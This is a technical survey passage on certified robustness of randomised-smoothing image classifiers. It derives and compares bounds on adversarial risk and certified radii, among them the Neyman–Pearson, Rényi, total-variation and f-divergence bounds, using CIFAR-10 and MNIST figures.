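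Zeng and colleagues also use the scaling argument to show, correctly, that a larger Δ gains nothing, because one can take the factor out of g and multiply the image by it instead. But their conclusion that orthogonal layers are general enough doesn't follow. Once the factor is removed, g has sensitivity 1 but need not be orthogonal. For example, diag(1, 0.1) has sensitivity 1 and is not orthogonal.

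A different approach is to measure sensitivity separately for each image. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *SPLITZ*, limit how fast g can change within a distance γ of the image, and write L(γ) for that local sensitivity. If the smoothed later layers have a certified radius R at g(x), the image has a certified radius of at least

the smaller of R/L(γ) and γ.

The second term is necessary because L(γ) does not cover perturbations larger than γ. Any γ gives a valid certificate, so the search for the best γ can be rough.

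The paper's toy example shows why local bounds help. Three inputs are multiplied by weights of 2, 2 and 1, clipped to between 0 and 1, and summed. The two linear layers have sensitivities 2 and √3, whose product is 3.46 (the paper prints 4). At the input (1, −1, 0), the first feature is stuck at its upper limit and the second at its lower limit, so only the third responds to a small change and the local sensitivity is 1. If R is 0.32 after this network, the local bound certifies a radius of 0.32, while the product bound certifies only 0.09.

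Zhong and Tandon add noise after the first convolution and penalise local sensitivity during training. The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four 2-norm radii. The figures for the other methods come from their own papers.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise on the image | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Orthogonal first layer with smoothing | 63.3% | 45.9% | 28.9% | 19.2% |
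| Best other result without extra data | 71.0% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |
| Denoising with a diffusion model, extra data | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| SPLITZ | 71.3% | 63.2% | 53.4% | 43.2% |

SPLITZ nearly doubles the certified accuracy of plain image noise at radius 1, but better training methods had already achieved most of that improvement, and SPLITZ beats the best of them by 3.4 percentage points. The diffusion denoiser does better at small radii. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, SPLITZ leads 62.3% to 48.3% at radius 2 but trails 80.2% to 83.3% at radius 1.5.

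A small sensitivity cannot explain these gains on its own because, by the scaling argument, halving g at a fixed σ has the same effect as doubling the noise. The first layer has to suppress changes that an attacker could make while keeping the differences between classes. An activation with an upper and a lower limit can do this for features that are saturated at either limit, which suits handwritten digits well because they are nearly black and white. Adding the noise after a later layer reduced certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 2, from 62.3% after the first layer to 51.0% after the second and 49.4% after the third. Zhong and Tandon attribute the decline to looser sensitivity bounds.

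Sensitivity bounds can also strengthen a certificate without splitting the network. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a bound on the classifier's local sensitivity to the usual smoothing argument, on the grounds that the outputs of classifiers trained with noise tend to change slowly near each input.

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, put randomness inside the network's blocks. Their certificate divides the gap between the two highest average scores by 4, rather than using the overlap of noisy distributions. This is valid if the whole network has a sensitivity of at most 2. They prove that limit for each block and then apply it to any stack of blocks. But sensitivities multiply, as they acknowledge for one component, so a stack of ten such blocks could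 have a sensitivity of 1,024.

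## How much accuracy can an attacker take from a randomised network?

The bounds so far limit how far an attack can shift the distribution of a network's answers. A user of the network would rather know how many more answers an attack will make wrong. In 2019 and 2021, Pinot and colleagues proved several inequalities about this increase in errors. Their results differ a lot in strength, and for Gaussian noise a standard result in statistics gives a better inequality than any of them.

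### Risk with and without an attacker

Take an image x with true label y, and let ŷ be one draw from M(x). The risk is the average probability of a wrong answer over the data distribution:

R = E[ P(ŷ ≠ y) ], with ŷ drawn from M(x).

The accuracy is 1 − R. The adversarial risk allows the attacker the worst perturbation of each image:

R_r = E[ max over ‖τ‖ ≤ r of P(ŷ ≠ y) ], with ŷ drawn from M(x + τ).

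Suppose "cat" is the right answer for the clear, ordinary and blurred pictures in the earlier example. The network's error probabilities on them are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.55 before the attack and 0.12, 0.50 and 0.75 after it. Averaging these, weighted by how common each kind of picture is, gives a risk of 0.228 and an adversarial risk of 0.285, so the attack lowers accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

The maximum is taken outside the probability because the attacker knows the image, the label and the network but not the noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) makes the same assumption and requires fresh noise for every query. If an attacker could predict the noise Z added to an image x, they would in effect be attacking the undefended network at x + Z, and none of the bounds below would apply. Adversarial risk counts only one answer per image.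 Even without an attack, an image with an error probability of 0.10 has a 65% chance of producing at least one wrong answer in ten tries.

### Adding the shift to the error

A wrong answer is an event, so if the total variation distance is at most ρ for every perturbation of size r, the error probability of each image rises by at most ρ, and so does the average:

R_r ≤ R + ρ.

For Gaussian noise added to the image, ρ = 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1. If the noise is added after layers with sensitivity Δ, Δr replaces r here and below.

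For every image, the bound uses the largest shift that any image can undergo. In the example, the blurred pictures require ρ to be 0.20, so the bound on adversarial risk is 0.43, while the true value is 0.28.

Pinot and colleagues concluded in 2021 that robustness and accuracy may not conflict for networks with a small ρ, because training for ordinary accuracy then also controls adversarial risk. They conceded that they had limited the trade-off without removing it, since the noise that makes ρ small also lowers accuracy on clean images.

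### The entropy bound

The 2019 paper contains a different additive bound. If the Rényi divergence of some order λ ≥ 1 is at most ρ, then

R_r − R ≤ 1 − e^(−ρ) · E[e^(−H)],

where H = −∑ p_k ln p_k is the Shannon entropy of the network's answer on the clean image. It is 0 when one label has probability 1, and ln K when all K labels are equally likely.

The proof compares an answer on the clean image with an independent answer on the attacked one.

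1. If the attacked answer is wrong and the clean answer is right, the two answers differ. The increase in error is therefore at most the probability that they differ.

2. Let the clean label probabilities be p_k and the attacked ones q_k. Independent answers agree with probability ∑ p_k q_k. Since the exponential function is convex, Jensen's inequality gives ∑ p_k q_k = ∑ p_k e^(ln q_k) ≥ exp(∑ p_k ln q_k).

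3. The last exponent equals −KL(p ‖ q) − H. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most ρ, so the answers agree with probability at least e^(−ρ−H). Averaging over images gives the bound.

If the perturbation is zero, then ρ = 0 and the attacker cannot reduce accuracy. But if the network outputs probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the entropy is 0.325 and the bound still allows an accuracy loss of 0.28.

Most of this comes from the independent draws in step 1. Two independent answers to the same image differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, even though both come from the same distribution. Jensen's inequality adds the other 0.10. An appendix to the 2019 paper has a variant that avoids Jensen's inequality by using ∑ p_k², the probability that two clean answers agree. Its bound is E[1 − ∑ p_k²] + ρ, where ρ is now the total variation limit, and at zero perturbation it equals exactly 0.18.

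Using the best joint draw instead of independent draws lowers the probability of a difference to the total variation distance. The proof then gives R_r ≤ R + ρ, with no entropy term.

The entropy term measures the network's own randomness, which the attacker doesn't control. Pinot and colleagues take the term as a sign of the tension between accuracy and robustness. But for a network that picks one of ten labels at random, the bound allows an accuracy loss of 0.90 at every r, which is nine times the network's accuracy, while the true loss is zero.

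### Multiplying the error

The 2021 paper also has a bound that multiplies the risk. It starts from the inequality for single events, μ(A) ≤ (e^ρ · ν(A))^((λ−1)/λ), and takes A to be a wrong answer. The power (λ−1)/λ is below 1, so the function is concave, and by Jensen's inequality the average over images is at most the function of the average:

R_r ≤ (e^ρ · R)^((λ−1)/λ).

Under Gaussian noise ρ = λr²/(2σ²), which grows with λ, while a larger λ also brings the power closer to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best order of λ = (σ/r) · √(2 ln(1/R)). Substituting it back gives

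R_r ≤ exp( −( √(ln(1/R)) − r/(σ√2) )² ),

as long as the best order is above 1.

The bound is simpler for Laplace noise, because the divergence is at most r/b at every order for a 1-norm attack of size r. λ can therefore grow without limit, and the bound becomes R_r ≤ e^(r/b) · R. A CIFAR-10 network that Pinot and colleagues trained with Laplace noise of standard deviation 0.5 had an accuracy of 84.6%. A 1-norm attack of size 0.1 can increase its error by a factor of at most 1.33, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 79.6%. Adding the total variation distance of 0.13 to the error instead would guarantee only 71.4%.

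A bound that multiplies the error, rather than adding to it, suits networks that are rarely wrong. With a total variation distance of 0.38, an additive bound allows an error of 0.01 to rise to 0.39. To reach that, an attack would have to move 0.38 of the probability onto an event that was almost impossible before, which Gaussian noise doesn't allow.

### The tight bound for Gaussian noise

We can find out what Gaussian noise allows an attacker to do by treating the attacker's problem as a statistical test. The network labels some set T of noisy images wrongly, and T has probability p under the clean distribution. We want to know how large the probability of T can become after a shift of size r.

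1. Let z be the coordinate of the noisy image along the direction of the shift, measured from the clean image. The density ratio of attacked to clean is exp((2rz − r²)/(2σ²)), which rises with z.

2. Let W be the half-space z ≥ c, with c chosen so that W also has clean probability p. The part of W outside T and the part of T outside W then have the same clean probability. The shift multiplies the first by at least the density ratio at c and the second by at most that ratio. So W ends up at least as probable as T. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that the most powerful test puts a threshold on the density ratio.

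3. W has clean probability Φ(−c/σ) = p, so c = −σΦ⁻¹(p). Its attacked probability is Φ((r − c)/σ), and the error probability of this image can therefore rise to at most g(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). A smaller shift gives a smaller value.

4. The slope of g at p is exp(−(r/σ)Φ⁻¹(p) − r²/(2σ²)), which falls as p rises, so g is concave. By Jensen's inequality the average of g(p) over images is at most g of the average error.

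The result is

R_r ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(R) + r/σ).

No bound that depends only on R, r and σ can improve on this one. Equality holds for a linear two-class network when every image lies on the correct side of the boundary at the same distance from it. The attacker then pushes each image straight towards the boundary, and T is the half-space W.

Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, study bounds of this shape for general pairs of distributions. They prove that the best such curve is the ROC curve of the density-ratio test, which plots the test's detection rate against its false-alarm rate. The total variation distance is the largest height of that curve above the diagonal. Using the distance alone amounts to assuming the largest gap everywhere. They illustrate the loss with two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, which is the case r = σ here:

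| Risk without attack | Tight bound on adversarial risk | Total variation | Multiplicative, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 0.176 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The total variation bound is exact at a risk of about 0.31, where the curve is farthest above the diagonal. The multiplicative bound comes close to the tight bound only when the network is almost always right.

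In a 2021 remark, Pinot and colleagues came close to the tight bound. They write that R_r ≤ f(R) if some function f satisfies M(x)(A) ≤ f(M(x + τ)(A)) for every event A and every allowed perturbation τ. They connect this with f-differential privacy and the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but they don't work out f for Gaussian noise or use it in their experiments.

The remark requires a convex f, and Pinot and colleagues kept the word "convex" in the 2022 journal version, but the averaging step needs a concave f. A convex function that runs from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1 can't rise above the diagonal, so it could only describe a network that no attack affects. The slip probably comes from the privacy literature, which draws the same curve upside down. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes privacy as a lower limit on the curve that plots a test's missed detections against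 its false alarms. That curve is 1 − g, which is convex because g is concave.

### One network under every bound

Pinot and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, and its clean accuracy is 0.824. It is a convenient test case for an attack of size r = 0.5. Both σ and r are on the [−1,1] scale, so the attack has size 0.25 on the [0,1] scale, which is enough to change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a little over 1/255.

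Here r/σ = 1 and R = 0.176, with a total variation distance of 0.383 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.5.

| Bound | Largest loss of accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tight Gaussian | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Total variation, exact | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Entropy, if every answer were certain | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Rényi divergence converted to total variation | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Multiplicative, λ = 1.86 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

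The entropy row shows a best case that a network with noisy answers won't reach. If the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.824 on every image and the remaining probability to one other label, the entropy bound would guarantee an accuracy of only 0.20.

The abstract of the 2021 paper reports a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 at r = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of over 0.82, but doesn't state σ. With σ = 0.5, the paper's total variation formula gives 0.44. The difference could come from a slightly more accurate network, a value read off a curve, or a misprint in the entropy formula, which has σ in place of σ², as in the introduction. The misprint could matter because the paper takes the smaller of the total variation loss and the entropy loss for each r. At σ = 0.5 it halves the exponent to 0.25. If the plots used the misprinted formula, an average e^(−H) of about 0.80 would give 0.45,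 whereas the correct exponent gives at most 0.43. Either way, 0.45 is a valid guarantee for this network, because the tight bound guarantees 0.47.

The tight bound also shows how much noise to use against an attack of a given size. The next table applies the bound to the accuracies that Pinot and colleagues measured in 2019 for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed at r = 0.1 | At r = 0.25 | At r = 0.5 |
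|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

Adding more noise makes a network more accurate under large attacks but less accurate under small ones. Of the four networks, the one with σ = 0.13 is the most accurate on clean images, but it loses almost all of its accuracy at r = 0.5.

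All these figures need only the average error, which takes one noisy run per test image to estimate, but using only the average can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the same risk of 0.176 came from a network that errs with probability 0.02 on half the images and 0.332 on the other half. Applying g to each half separately would guarantee an accuracy of 0.57 instead of 0.47, because confident predictions lose less accuracy. Finding out which images are in which half would take many noisy runs per image, as computing per-input radii does.

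Zargarbashi and colleagues use the averaged bound to build a certificate that takes little compute and to limit how often it approves an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped. In one version of their method, they invert the bound. To keep the false-approval rate under attack below 5% at r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, they would tune the certificate until its false-approval rate on noisy clean images is below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or about 2.7%, with a small correction for sample size. The guarantee holds on average over future inputs, not for any one input, and the rate can exceed 5% for a particular calibration sample.

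### From training images to new ones

These bounds use the risk on the whole data distribution, which can't be observed but can be estimated well from a held-out test set. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 0.824 has a standard error of 0.004. Allowing for two standard errors lowers the guarantee from 0.47 to about 0.46.

Pinot and colleagues tried in 2021 to do without a test set by bounding how far the risk R can exceed R_S, the average error on the n training images. Cover the training images with balls of radius r, and let N be the smallest number of balls that suffices. Two images in the same ball with the same label have error probabilities within ρ of the value at the ball's centre, so a robust network behaves almost like a table with one entry for each ball and label. There are NK entries, where K is the number of labels. A standard theorem then gives, with probability at least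 1 − δ over the choice of training images,

R − R_S ≤ 2√(NK/n) + 2ρ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

(Here δ is an ordinary failure probability, unlike the δ of differential privacy. The paper's introduction gives the middle term as ρ, but its theorems yield 2ρ.)

The result applies to every network that is robust in total variation, whatever its architecture or number of weights. If the images occupied a region small enough that N stayed fixed as n grew, the first term would shrink like 1/√n, and robust learning would need about as much data as ordinary learning.

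For photographs, N is far too large. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten labels, so twelve balls would have to cover all the images to bring the first term down to 0.1. But two images in a ball of radius 0.5 differ by at most 1.0 in the 2-norm, which is about 4.6 steps out of 255 per colour value if spread evenly. Only near-duplicates are that close, so N must be close to n and the first term close to 2√10 = 6.3, although the quantity being bounded can't exceed 1. Larger balls would reduce N, but they raise ρ, and at r = σ the term 2ρ is already 0.77.

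Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that covering the whole space of images takes a number of balls exponential in the dimension, and they suggest looking at narrower classes of networks. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) bounds the smoothed classifier's error on its worst class using a Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the covering number. The divergence is between two distributions over the network's weights, one of them fixed before training.

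## How large a perturbation can be certified for a single input?

The bounds on adversarial risk hold on average over images, whereas the smoothed classifier gets a certified radius for each image. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely labels for an image x. We want the largest r for which we can prove, from p₁ and p₂ alone, that no perturbation shorter than r makes another label the most likely.

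### The smallest change that unseats the top label

Li and colleagues compute how far the label probabilities on the attacked image must diverge from those on the original, measured by Rényi divergence, before the top label can change. If the divergence is below this threshold right after the noise is added, the top label can't change, because the later layers can't increase the divergence.

The threshold uses a generalised mean of the two probabilities,

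m = [½ · (p₁^(1−λ) + p₂^(1−λ))]^(1/(1−λ)),

which is the harmonic mean at λ = 2 and approaches the geometric mean as λ falls to 1. If P and Q have different top labels, then

D_λ(Q ‖ P) ≥ −ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2m).

The proof looks for the cheapest Q, meaning the one closest to P.

1. The divergence depends on Q through the sum ∑ p_i^(1−λ) q_i^λ. The cheapest Q only just brings the runner-up level with the top label. Going past a tie, or tying with a weaker rival, costs more.

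2. In a tie both labels have the same probability q. Their two terms add up to 2m^(1−λ) q^λ, exactly as if both labels had started at m.

3. The starting values now total N = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2m, which is less than 1. The closest distribution to them is the same list divided by N. Its sum is N^(1−λ), so its divergence is −ln N.

(The printed proof has −2m where the total needs +2m, but the lemma is correct. An appendix by Cohen and colleagues reprints the bound with a misplaced exponent.)

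Gaussian noise on the image allows a divergence of λr²/(2σ²). Setting this equal to −ln N and solving for r gives

r = σ · √(−(2/λ) · ln N),

and any order λ above 1 gives a valid radius, so one takes the largest. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, order 2 gives m = 0.18 and N = 0.36, and the radius is 1.01σ. The best order is just under 1.5, where the radius is 1.03σ. The choice of order matters little here. With only two labels, orders 1 and 2 even give the same radius, σ · √(−ln(4p₁p₂)).

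The same lemma handles Laplace noise, for which the best choice is to let λ grow without limit. Then m falls to p₂, the divergence of the noise rises to r/b, and the certified 1-norm radius is

r = −b · ln(1 − p₁ + p₂).

For label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this bound is 1.61b, compared with 1.10b from PixelDP, which bounds the two probabilities separately. Li and colleagues get a larger bound because they compare whole distributions, whose probabilities must sum to 1.

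With two labels, nobody can improve the Laplace radius without knowing more about the network. Suppose the rival label wins whenever the noise on one pixel exceeds some cutoff, which happens with probability 0.1. The tail of Laplace noise is exponential, so raising the pixel by r multiplies this probability by exactly e^(r/b) until the probability reaches ½, at r = b · ln 5 ≈ 1.61b. Li and colleagues credit the proof that the radius can't be improved to a separate paper on 1-norm certificates.

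### The half-space that does the most damage

For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues obtained a larger radius by asking which network would be most vulnerable to a given attack. With noise added, the network in the earlier examples labels the ordinary picture cat with probability 0.60, dog with 0.30 and fox with 0.10. The noisy images that it labels "dog" therefore form a region with probability 0.30 under the original noise. An attacker would want that region to lie where the perturbation raises its probability most.

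The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also gave the tight bound on adversarial risk, implies that the worst dog region is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a plane perpendicular to the perturbation.

The earlier calculation for wrong answers applies to this region too. An attack of size r can raise the rival's probability to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ).

For the top label the attacker wants the reverse, a region on the near side of a plane, from which the perturbation moves the noise away. Its probability can fall no lower than

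Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ).

The prediction is safe as long as the lower limit on the top label exceeds the upper limit on the rival. Since Φ is increasing, this happens exactly when Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ exceeds Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ, and the certified radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The certified radius for the ordinary picture is 0.39σ. At that distance, cat and dog could both have a probability of 0.446. Less likely classes such as fox need no separate check, because their upper limits are lower than dog's. If all that is known about the other classes is that their probabilities add up to 1 − p₁, the formula becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁), which gives 0.25σ for this picture.

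On handwritten digits with σ = 0.7, Li and colleagues certified at least 51% accuracy against 2-norm attacks of size 1.4, or 2σ. With two labels, their formula requires a top probability of about 0.9925 to certify that radius. The Neyman–Pearson formula requires only 0.977, so a network could make three times as many mistakes under noise and still get the same certified radius.

The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula. Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes large images easier to protect. If an image has twice the width and height, the network can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise, so σ and the certified radius can both double. The argument is correct, but the same visible change also has twice the 2-norm in the larger image, so the larger radius covers about the same visible changes as before.

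### Reaching the radius in small steps

Yang and colleagues have another way to derive radii, which works for many kinds of noise. Let w(p) be the fastest rate at which a region of probability p can gain probability when the attacker starts to move the image. To overturn a prediction with top probability p₁, the other labels together have to grow from 1 − p₁ to ½, so the attack must be at least as long as

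∫ dp / w(p), taken from 1 − p₁ to ½.

For Gaussian noise, the rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density, and the integral is σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). For Laplace noise and 1-norm attacks, the rate is p/b for p up to ½, and the integral is −b · ln(2(1 − p₁)). This matches the radius of Li and colleagues when there are two labels. Uniform noise between −a and a has a constant rate of 1/(2a), which gives a 1-norm radius of 2a(p₁ − ½).

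Certificates from uniform noise have an upper limit of a because the rate is constant. For Gaussian and Laplace noise, the rate falls towards zero as p does, so a rival class whose probability starts near zero needs a very large perturbation to reach ½.

This method lets the attacker choose a new worst region at every step, although a real network's regions are fixed. It can therefore underestimate the true radius for some kinds of noise. It doesn't for these three, because the region that grows fastest at the start keeps growing fastest. For noise with spherical or cubic contours, Yang and colleagues also give an exact method that computes the probabilities in the Neyman–Pearson lemma one contour at a time.

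### What the radius is tight against

Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius is tight. For every perturbation longer than r, some network has exactly these label probabilities on x but gives a different smoothed answer on the attacked image. This network answers "cat" on one side of a plane perpendicular to the perturbation, "dog" beyond a second, parallel plane, and "fox" in the strip between them. If only p₁ and p₂ are known, the perturbations that can be certified form exactly a ball of radius r.

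A two-label network with a single flat boundary reaches the limit. If the image lies at distance D from the boundary, the noise carries it across with probability 1 − Φ(D/σ), so p₁ = Φ(D/σ) and the certified radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁) is exactly D. Smoothing changes none of this network's answers, and increasing σ lowers p₁ by just enough to keep the radius at D.

The formula is tight for a whole class of networks, which implies little about any one of them. The network most vulnerable to an attack to the left differs from the one most vulnerable to an attack upwards, because each has its boundary perpendicular to the attack. A network with one flat boundary is vulnerable at distance r in only one direction, but the formula treats every direction as equally vulnerable.

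### The radii side by side

The table gives certified 2-norm radii, in units of σ, for Gaussian noise on the image. It covers the methods above, plus total variation and two other divergences from *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020), which applies the argument of Li and colleagues to a series of divergences. In the first column, a third label has the remaining probability of 0.10.

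| Method | 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.999 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, standard formula | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.32 | 0.94 | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.33 | 1.01 | 1.80 | 2.35 |
| Rényi divergence, best order | 0.33 | 1.03 | 1.91 | 2.58 |
| Total variation distance | 0.38 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Neyman–Pearson | 0.39 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |

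The values follow from the formulas, two of which are misprinted in Hayes's table. The Kullback–Leibler row lacks a factor of 2, which makes that divergence look weaker than it is. The total variation row divides the gap between the top two class probabilities by 2 instead of 4. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this error would give a radius of 2.56σ, twice the largest that can be guaranteed.

The total variation distance does almost as well as the best method when the top two labels have similar probabilities. Hayes observes this for the two-label case. A small shift changes the probability of a half-space most when the half-space's edge passes near the image, and such a half-space has a probability of about ½. When both labels have probabilities near ½, their worst regions are therefore close to the one that defines the total variation distance.

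For confident predictions the total variation radius stops growing. The top label is safe if its lead exceeds twice the distance, so

r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(½ + (p₁ − p₂)/4).

The lead is at most 1, so the argument of Φ⁻¹ is at most ¾ and the radius is at most 2σ · Φ⁻¹(¾) = 1.35σ. At that radius, the total variation between the two noise distributions is ½. A bound based only on total variation has to allow for an attacker moving half the probability from a label that always won to one that never did, even though Gaussian noise makes this impossible.

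Rényi divergence does record it, and its radius keeps growing, but the radius is still smaller than it could be for another reason. With label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, even the worst network reaches a tie only under an attack of 1.28σ. An attack of that size gives the noise a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.82, while moving the labels to a tie takes a divergence of only 0.51. The rest of the divergence comes from detail that the label discards, since a label shows only which side of a boundary the noisy image fell on. The Rényi certificate has to be calculated as if the attacker could use all of the divergence.

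### Where the f-divergence framework fits

*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) treats these methods as versions of one optimisation problem. An f-divergence between distributions with densities p and q is the average of f(p/q) over draws from q, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Taking f(t) = t · ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance. The Rényi divergence of order λ is an increasing function of the f-divergence with f(t) = t^λ − 1.

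The framework covers every distribution within a given f-divergence of the original noise, not only the shifted noise, and finds the one that is worst for the classifier. This problem is convex and therefore efficient to solve. The framework also works with non-Gaussian noise. *CRFL* (2021) uses the same approach with noise on the weights of a model that several parties train together, to certify predictions against backdoors that one party might plant during training.

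The larger set also contains distributions that no shift of the noise could produce, which can make the radius too small. The size of the shortfall depends on which divergences one limits. Limiting a single Rényi divergence gives the radius of Li and colleagues. The function f(t) = max(t − e^ε, 0) defines a hockey-stick divergence, and a limit of δ on it is exactly the (ε, δ) inequality of differential privacy. PixelDP uses one such limit. Using the limits for every ε at once recovers the whole privacy curve and therefore the Neyman–Pearson radius, which is how f-differential privacy gives 1.28σ.

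### Knowing more than two probabilities

If a certified radius is tight, a better proof can't enlarge it from the same information, but using more information about the network can. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) therefore argues that the known limitations come from current certification methods, not from smoothing itself.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) also uses the gradient, which measures how fast the top label's probability changes as the image changes. The gradient exists because noise makes this probability a smooth function of the image, even though the labels change abruptly at a boundary. Its magnitude is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁))/σ, and only a network with one flat boundary reaches that limit. A smaller measured gradient rules out the worst-case half-space.

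The worst remaining region for the top label is a slab between two parallel planes. For a slab that extends from w₂σ to w₁σ along the attack, with the image at 0, the conditions are

Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p₁ and φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ · (length of the gradient).

The certified radius is the shift at which the slab's probability falls to ½. With p₁ = 0.9 and half the maximum gradient, it is 1.43σ, up from 1.28σ when only p₁ is known. The next table shows the most that knowing the gradient can add to the radius, which happens when the gradient is zero and the slab is centred on the image.

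| Top label's probability | Radius without the gradient | Radius if the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |

Uncertain predictions gain the most from the extra information. In the experiments, the improvement was small against general 2-norm attacks but much larger against 1-norm attacks and attacks confined to one colour channel. A 2-norm attacker can move the input directly against the gradient, where the extra information helps least. The worst 1-norm attack changes a single colour value, and the gradient usually has only a small component along any one colour value.

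The obvious way to estimate the gradient also requires far too many noisy runs for an image with thousands of values, so Mohapatra and colleagues designed a more efficient estimator for the gradient's length.

In principle, a certificate could also use second, third and higher derivatives. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that under Gaussian noise, the complete set of derivatives at one image determines the label probabilities at every other image. A certificate that used all of them would give the exact safe region, provided the classifier abstains whenever no label has a probability above ½. The impossibility results for the infinity-norm don't apply to such certificates, because those results assume that the certificate uses only label probabilities. The method is far from practical, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 first derivatives and about 4.7 million second derivatives, all of which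 must be estimated from noisy runs.

Scores provide information that takes less computation to obtain. Suppose a network gives the top label an average score of 0.9. If the score is 1 on 90% of noisy images and 0 on the rest, an attack of size σ could lower the average to 0.61. If the score is 1 on half the images and 0.8 on the other half, the average can fall no lower than 0.83, because no attack can push the score below 0.8. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* reports better guarantees on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the certificate uses the distribution of the scores and not just their average.

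### Choosing the noise for each image

The tight radius is calculated for a fixed σ, but the best σ varies from image to image. Of the noise levels that Cohen and colleagues tried on ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, while σ = 1 was best at a radius of 3, where it certified 12% of images. But the network with σ = 1 labelled only 44% of clean images correctly, compared with 67% for the network with σ = 0.25. It would be better to use a lot of noise only on images that the network still classifies correctly despite the noise.

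Choosing the noise level σ separately for each image makes certification harder, because an attacker who changes the image may also change σ. In high dimensions, even a slight difference in σ is easy to detect. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55σ, give or take 0.7σ. Raising σ by 5% adds 2.8σ to the length, four times the normal variation, so the two noise levels can be distinguished by length even if the image is unchanged.

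In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník and colleagues (2021) find that the Rényi divergence between Gaussian noises with different σ contains a term proportional to the input dimension. At order 1, a 1% increase in σ on a CIFAR-10 image adds 0.31 to the divergence. If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total divergence must stay below 0.51, so this increase reduces the certified radius from 1.01σ to 0.64σ. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the same 1% adds 15, which is far above the limit, so no radius can be certified.

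Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this problem by certifying the choice of noise as well as the label. (The 2024 paper on dual smoothing and the curse of dimensionality describes a different method.) Theirs has two stages:

1. A smoothed classifier with a fixed noise level looks at the image and picks one of a few candidate values of σ. Its answer comes with a certified radius R₁, within which the choice of σ can't change.

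2. An ordinary smoothed classifier labels the image using the chosen σ and certifies its own radius R₂.

The final certificate covers perturbations up to the smaller of R₁ and R₂. Sun and colleagues prove this using the limit on how fast Φ⁻¹ of a label probability can change, an approach they present as a way around the problem with the Neyman–Pearson proof. A simpler argument seems to be enough. Within R₁ every image gets the same σ, so the system behaves exactly like a smoothed classifier with one fixed noise level, and any valid certificate for that classifier applies.

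To train the first stage, they certify each training image at every candidate σ and record which value gives the largest radius. They use only 100 noisy runs per certificate, since the result is just a training label. The fixed noise in the first stage is at least as large as the largest candidate, so that R₁ doesn't automatically limit the result. Even so, with a fixed σ of 1, certifying a radius of 1 requires the first stage to pick the same candidate on at least 84% of noisy copies.

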